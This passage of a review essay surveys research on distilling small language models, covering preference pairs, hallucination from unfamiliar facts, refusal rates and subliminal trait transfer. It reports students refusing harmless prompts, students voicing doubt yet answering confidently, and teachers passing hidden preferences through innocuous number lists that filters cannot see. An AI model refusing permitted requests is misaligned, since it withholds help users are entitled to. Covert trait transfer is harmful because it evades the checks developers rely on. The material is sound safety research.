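The left side is the useful signal. The noise measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's own errors. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the values of $\alpha$ are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the signal is $0.28 \times 0.35 \approx 0.10$. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the noise is usually smaller than the signal. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

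The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but real language models often make the same mistakes for the same reasons. It also requires training to stop at the right time. It doesn't cover a capacity gap, because the student has exactly the same form as the correct answer and could in principle learn it perfectly.

### Do weak pairs help small students?

Most of Geng and colleagues' students had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main exception was a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant, which they trained on preference pairs from older, weaker models. DPO raised its average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, whereas SFT on the preferred answers lowered it to 54.0. The DPO result is encouraging, but they didn't train the same student on pairs from stronger models.

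A later study found much less benefit for a smaller student. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on its original preference data, which came from many models and an LLM judge. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When they rewrote the answers using just one larger and one smaller model, and always preferred the larger model's answer, the score fell by a mean of 0.14 points across the several pairs they tested.

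Their explanation is that a student can learn to tell the two writers apart without learning which answer is better. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller one's, then guessing from that feature alone picks out the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, since it teaches the same shortcut. When many models write the answers, the one that uses more headings is preferred in only some of the pairs. Adding more models helped most of the students tested, even without a judge.

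Small size doesn't seem to be the main problem, because students with 7 and 8 billion parameters also did much better with the many-model data. That makes the result hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where a single pair matched the original data. The two groups used different pairs, however. Geng and colleagues got their best results from Qwen2.5, while Curci and colleagues used Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, so the method may depend on finding two models that differ more in quality than in style.

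*Olmo 3* (2025) applies the idea in a full training recipe for open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It reports that more SFT on reasoning traces from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 made its models worse, but that the same traces helped when paired with worse answers. Reinforcement learning also worked better after this preference training than directly after SFT. These results support learning from contrast, but they don't show that a weak teacher is enough for a small assistant, because the preferred answers came from a strong model and the students weren't small.

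### Should preference training come before distillation?

A developer can distill a larger model into a small one and then train the small one on preferences, or train the larger model on preferences before distilling it. The first order takes less compute and is more common. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that the first order is a mistake because distillation tends to remove rare behaviors and preference training can't easily bring them back.

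Preference training of a distilled student can face two obstacles. If the student almost never produces a behavior, its samples contain few examples to reward. And if the distilled student is also the reference model, training penalizes it for moving away from the narrow range of answers it already gives. In reinforcement learning, the penalty is $\beta\log(p_S/p_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, a good answer earns a reward of 1, and the student now gives that answer with probability 0.2. If the reference gave it with probability 0.01, the penalty is 0.30, less than the reward. If the reference gave it with probability one in a million, the penalty is 1.22, more than the reward.

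DPO has a similar weakness, but its severity depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected answer 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one. The pair starts with a training weight of 0.5, like any other. By the time the student assigns both answers equal probability, the weight has dropped to 0.33 if $\beta = 0.1$, so the student is still learning substantially from the pair. If $\beta = 1$, the weight has dropped to 0.001 and the student has practically stopped learning from it.

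Cha and Cho first tested their argument on points in a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, and preference training should reinforce one of them. A larger model can represent six clusters, and a small model distilled from it only three or four. Before any preference training, the larger model produced more than twice as many points with the highest reward as the three-cluster model. Over 20 runs of each setting, aligning the larger model first and then distilling it gave higher rewards and more consistent results than the reverse order, with both reinforcement learning and DPO. Longer training didn't make up for distilling first.

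Cha and Cho then used SmolLM2 models. They treated text from the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution, trained a 360-million-parameter model on it, and distilled that model into one with 135 million parameters. They compared preference training on the 135-million model with preference training on the 360-million model followed by distillation to 135 million. Over three runs, preference training before distillation gave higher rewards. It also covered more of the original text distribution with reinforcement learning, but slightly less with DPO. Cha and Cho attribute that loss to the final distillation, which increases precision but reduces variety, and say a developer can adjust the balance through the sampling temperature. They also concede that real models rarely give a forgotten behavior a probability of exactly zero.

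This is weak evidence about assistants. Every text began from the single prompt "The", and no person or judge compared any answers. The reward came from another 135-million-parameter model trained on low-temperature samples, so it favored common text rather than rare, desirable behavior. The 360-million-parameter model had both more variety and more parameters, and either could have made it easier to align.

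Gao and colleagues' experiments are closer to practice and support part of the advice. When students learned to match a teacher's probabilities on preference data, a teacher already trained with DPO produced better students than one trained only with SFT. The difference on MT-Bench was 0.21 for the 0.5-billion-parameter student and 0.46 for the 1.8-billion-parameter one. So it helps to align the teacher before distilling it, though these students still gained from further preference training.

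Another option is to keep the small student but use a stronger teacher as the reference model in DPO, as *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) does. It compares stretches of text instead of tokens so that the two models can have different vocabularies. A reference that already favors the preferred answer gives that pair more weight, so a rare but good answer keeps influencing training for longer. This would avoid one of Cha and Cho's obstacles but not the other, since a new reference doesn't make the student produce the missing behavior in its own samples.

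### Is there a capacity gap for preferences?

None of these studies has shown a capacity gap for a small student. In the only direct comparison of teacher sizes, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student did better with the larger teacher. A capacity gap doesn't readily explain the harmful pairings with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, because the same model's answers helped when the rejected answers came from much weaker models. The student in those pairings also had 8 billion parameters, well above the sizes at which written answers have caused the most trouble.

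The evidence for a capacity gap still comes from training students on a teacher's written answers or to match its token probabilities. Testing a single student with two teachers is too little to rule out a gap in preference training, especially for students below a billion parameters. The risk is probably greater when the strong teacher writes the preferred answers, because DPO may then have to raise the probability of text the student would hardly ever produce. This problem doesn't arise when the teacher only ranks the student's own answers.

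Researchers could test the effects of ranking and writing answers separately by training a 1-billion-parameter student with teachers of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters from one family. Each teacher would first rank the same set of the student's answers, then write preferred answers to pair with the same rejected ones. If the largest teacher produced a weaker student than the smaller teachers did only when it wrote the answers, a developer could still use it to rank them.

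## Facts, admissions of ignorance and refusals in small students

An assistant should also keep to facts it knows, admit ignorance, and refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. If students learned these habits less well than problem-solving from a far stronger teacher, they could score high in mathematics and still be worse assistants. In the broadest comparison, students of stronger teachers were not consistently worse at refusals. Factual accuracy is a greater worry, because a strong teacher's answers contain many details that a small student has never learned.

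### Answers the student has no basis for

Suppose a training example asks where Benedict is, and the teacher answers "Hubbard County". A student that never learned anything about this place can't work out the answer, but SFT still pushes it to name the county. It may memorize the fact, but it may also learn a broader habit of naming a plausible place whenever a user asks about a town, even if it should say that it doesn't know.

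Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used questions like this one to measure the harm in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and took the answers from a database, not from a teacher. Before training, they had the model answer each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

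The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model had memorized everything, the unknown facts had seriously reduced its accuracy. The table compares training only on facts the model could sometimes recall with training only on unknown ones. It gives accuracy in percent on questions that weren't in the training data.

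| Training facts | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has fitted, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, a model should score about 40.6% when it has fitted only the known ones and about 36.4% when it has fitted both. Developers often fine-tune for only two or three passes, so they may avoid most of this drop.

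The group also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the ordinary model answered everything and got 43.0% right. Across all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Most users would probably accept that trade on a medical question, but perhaps not where a wrong guess does little harm.

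### Guessing or forgetting?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that training on unknown facts makes a model less accurate on facts it used to know, which is a different explanation from the obvious one that it learns to guess. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion. After training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other facts that the model used to know had fallen by about 15 points from its peak. It stayed stable when the unknown facts were left out of the training.

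The group then trained models on invented facts. Some were about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others were about random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model could start making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random codes did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. If the model had just learned to guess, both kinds of facts should have caused mistakes, so the main cause seems to be that new facts overwrite similar old ones.

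This result measures only forgetting, because the group counted errors only on questions that the model had answered correctly before training. The student may still guess when a user asks about something it never knew, which is when guessing matters most. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same manner as the unfamiliar examples in their training data. A student trained on confident answers to unfamiliar questions would then answer other unfamiliar questions confidently too.

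Forgetting was also milder with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 general instructions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on facts it had known fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, accuracy rose to 85.2% instead, and the model also did slightly better on AlpacaEval. Developers can use this penalty with any teacher.

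### Keeping the teacher but editing its facts

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested another remedy on longer answers. They split each training answer into separate claims, had GPT-5-mini write five questions about each claim, and asked the base model each question twice. If the base model couldn't recall a claim consistently, GPT-5-mini removed it from the answer. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

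The group trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on several versions of 3,468 human-written answers, then asked each resulting model for 500 short biographies.

| Training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers to factual questions | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Original, without improbable claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
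| Original, without claims it couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The last model was far more cautious. It made about 2,000 unsupported claims, compared with 9,000 for the model trained on the original answers, but it made only half as many supported claims. The group reports that the ordinary model made things up about almost all the people the cautious model declined to write about.

Some of this caution may come from imitation, because the training data contained refusals. GPT-5-mini could replace an answer with a refusal when too little of it survived the editing. Removing improbable claims without adding refusals made the model more accurate but no more likely to decline. Becker and colleagues also report reproducing the effect on made-up claims by changing only the share of known claims in the data.

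The compatibility view doesn't easily explain the second row. The base model's own answers should suit it perfectly, but training on them didn't reduce false claims. A model can assign high probability to an invented date of birth, so a developer who chooses a teacher by how familiar its answers are to the student still has to check whether those answers are true.

All three groups varied the training facts, not the teacher. A stronger teacher probably mentions more facts that a small student doesn't know, but these experiments don't measure how many more, or how much harm they do. The closest test of teachers is the TruthfulQA comparison in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, where the teacher's size made almost no difference within a model family. But TruthfulQA measures how well a model avoids common falsehoods, which isn't the same as admitting ignorance.

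### Imitating ChatGPT, and what has changed since

Developers first saw this problem on a large scale in 2023, when many of them fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters this way in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Training also brought the models' style close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

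Training on a broad set of ChatGPT conversations did not give smaller models ChatGPT's factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after this training, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. The researchers suggested that developers might do better to avoid imitating stronger models, since the student would learn to guess.

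The drop probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, and a student that has learned to chat may give the right answer within a longer reply. When the group trained the models on 6,000 short questions and answers from ChatGPT in the style of the test, the scores rose to 22 and 27. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer briefly. The study used only one teacher, so it can't show whether a weaker one would have done less harm.

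Results from later distilled models have overturned part of the 2023 conclusion. Students that start from stronger base models and imitate worked solutions gain real ability in mathematics, as Luo and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student did. Their general knowledge has changed less. In Feuer and Hegde's comparison, the choice of teacher changed students' chat scores far more than their knowledge scores.

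Distillation doesn't have to make a small model overconfident. Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies in the test by Becker and colleagues, and evidence supported 60.5% of the claims it made. The Qwen team trained the original version of that assistant on the outputs of larger models, but the test used a later release that may have been trained differently.

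### Students that notice their doubts and answer anyway

DeepSeek trained a family of distilled students, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on reasoning traces from its model DeepSeek-R1. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that these students often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found similar behavior in the students with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which showed signs of recognizing that a question had no answer but often failed to say so in their final answers.

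This happened at several sizes, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to be the whole cause, and the teacher may be partly responsible. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes teachers overconfident and that their students inherit the overconfidence. If a wrong guess earns no less reward than an admission of ignorance, training doesn't encourage a model to admit ignorance. A teacher with excellent test scores could then be a poor source of answers about obscure facts.

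Training on a teacher's probabilities might make a student more cautious than training on its written answers, since the probabilities show where several answers are plausible. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), students of 350 million to 1 billion parameters did better on hallucination tests after learning from a Llama 2 teacher's probabilities than after ordinary fine-tuning. A large teacher can therefore help very small students with facts, but this result doesn't show that the largest teacher helps most. An overconfident teacher would presumably pass on its overconfidence through its probabilities.

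### Refusals by student size

Refusals also varied with the student's size in the DeepSeek family. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter student fully refused 18.0% of safe prompts that merely sounded dangerous, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students each fully refused 4.8%. The two larger students still weren't reliably safe, since they fully refused only 24.5% and 26.5% of the unsafe prompts.

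A student that rarely refuses unsafe prompts may be imitating its teacher successfully. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, without an external safety filter, the teacher gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of test prompts and refused only 5.6%. A student can't learn to refuse from a teacher that rarely does, but these students had the capacity to refuse. Further safety training raised the 14-billion-parameter student's refusals of unsafe prompts to 87.0%, and the students kept roughly the same scores in mathematics and programming.

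Other results are less consistent. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that the smallest student gave the most harmful answers, while the 32-billion-parameter student was generally the best at refusing and the 70-billion one had mixed results. On the over-refusal tests in *aiXamine* (2025), where a higher score means fewer needless refusals, the distilled model scored higher than the ordinary Qwen2.5 assistant at 7 billion parameters (89.9 against 83.3) but lower at 14 billion (79.4 against 89.5).

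None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. DeepSeek built its 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students from models specialized in mathematics, its 14- and 32-billion-parameter students from general Qwen models, and the others from Llama models. The small students' needless refusals could come from their mathematical base models as easily as from their size.

### The same student with different teachers

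Two studies hold the student fixed and change the teacher. Both use deliberative alignment, in which the teacher receives a request and a written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. An automatic judge removes unsafe answers. The student then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, compared several teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. Smaller reasoning models taught it to refuse better than larger ones did, although a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. They attribute this to the capacity gap. But the comparison used only 250 prompts. If a student gives unsafe answers to about 12% of them, the difference between two students has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

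In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) ran a much larger test with seven teachers and six students. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that each student answered unsafely. All the teachers except QwQ are DeepSeek's distilled models.

| Teacher | Qwen, 0.5B | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 1B | Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 14B |
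|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 18.7 | | 51.1 | 24.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 14.4 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen, 7B | 16.4 | 21.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 17.8 |
| Llama, 8B | 11.6 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, 14B | 14.0 | 44.1 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen, 32B | 15.4 | 25.6 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 21.0 |
| Llama, 70B | 13.7 | 47.3 | 20.3 | 18.8 | 28.6 | 19.3 |
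| QwQ, 32B | 37.6 | 20.4 | 44.3 | 67.3 | 35.5 | 54.2 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter student did about equally well with teachers of 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, although the capacity view predicts that the smallest student should have the most trouble with the largest teacher. The 1.5-billion student, the same model that Shi and colleagues used, did best with the 70-billion teacher. Only the Llama student's results resemble the predicted failure, and even there the 32-billion teacher did much less harm than the 14-billion one.

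A shared family doesn't explain the results either. The Llama student's best and worst teachers were both Llama models. QwQ and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen started from the same base model, so size can't explain why QwQ was so much worse for most students. QwQ's 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter students also solved only about 5% of school mathematics problems. Their answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so some may have been cut off before they finished.

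The weaker teachers more clearly reduced general ability. The 14-billion student solved 44.2% of the school mathematics problems after learning from the 1.5-billion teacher and 87.1% after learning from the 32-billion one. For the 0.5-billion student, the choice of teacher hardly mattered (12.3% and 13.7%). A developer who picked a weak teacher to make a mid-sized assistant safer could therefore make it much less capable for little or no gain in safety.

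Each combination seems to have been trained only once, so the smaller differences may not replicate. The two papers' scores also aren't comparable. On one test they share, with the same judge, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter student gave unsafe answers to 8.4% of prompts in one paper and 41.9% in the other. A student that refused everything would get a perfect safety score in both.

What the student learned earlier may matter more than the teacher's strength. Pathmanathan and Huang found that after training, the student's unsafe answers were closer than its safe ones to what the original student would have written. Often the student answered the same request safely on most other attempts, so it had learned the new behavior but sometimes fell back on the old one.

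The training method also matters. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's safe answers made students less safe, and cites a study in which matching the teacher's probabilities harmed safety even more. *SafeSteer* (2026) had better results with on-policy distillation. Its teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the students became safer without copying the needless refusals.

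### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can pick up some of its teacher's habits even when nobody can find them in the training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example from their experiment, in which they told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists never mentioned cats, but a student trained on them sometimes showed a preference for cats. The effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

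*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can predict those numbers better by shifting in the same direction, so it picks up the preference. In another model, shifting in the corresponding direction helps less in predicting the same numbers.

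The advice to prefer a teacher from the student's own family rests mainly on better chat scores, but such a teacher can also pass on its preferences much more strongly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen2.5 model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favorite in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

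But using a teacher from a different family offers less protection than this suggests. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and sizes, and in both directions between two families with similar tokenizers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites research in which hidden traits crossed families when the training data was ordinary language, which is what chat assistants learn from. These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, and they don't show how often a dangerous trait would spread this way. Filtering the teacher's answers can't reliably remove a trait that leaves no visible trace in them, so a developer should test the teacher's conduct before using its data. A teacher from another family could suit the student less well and still pass on the trait.
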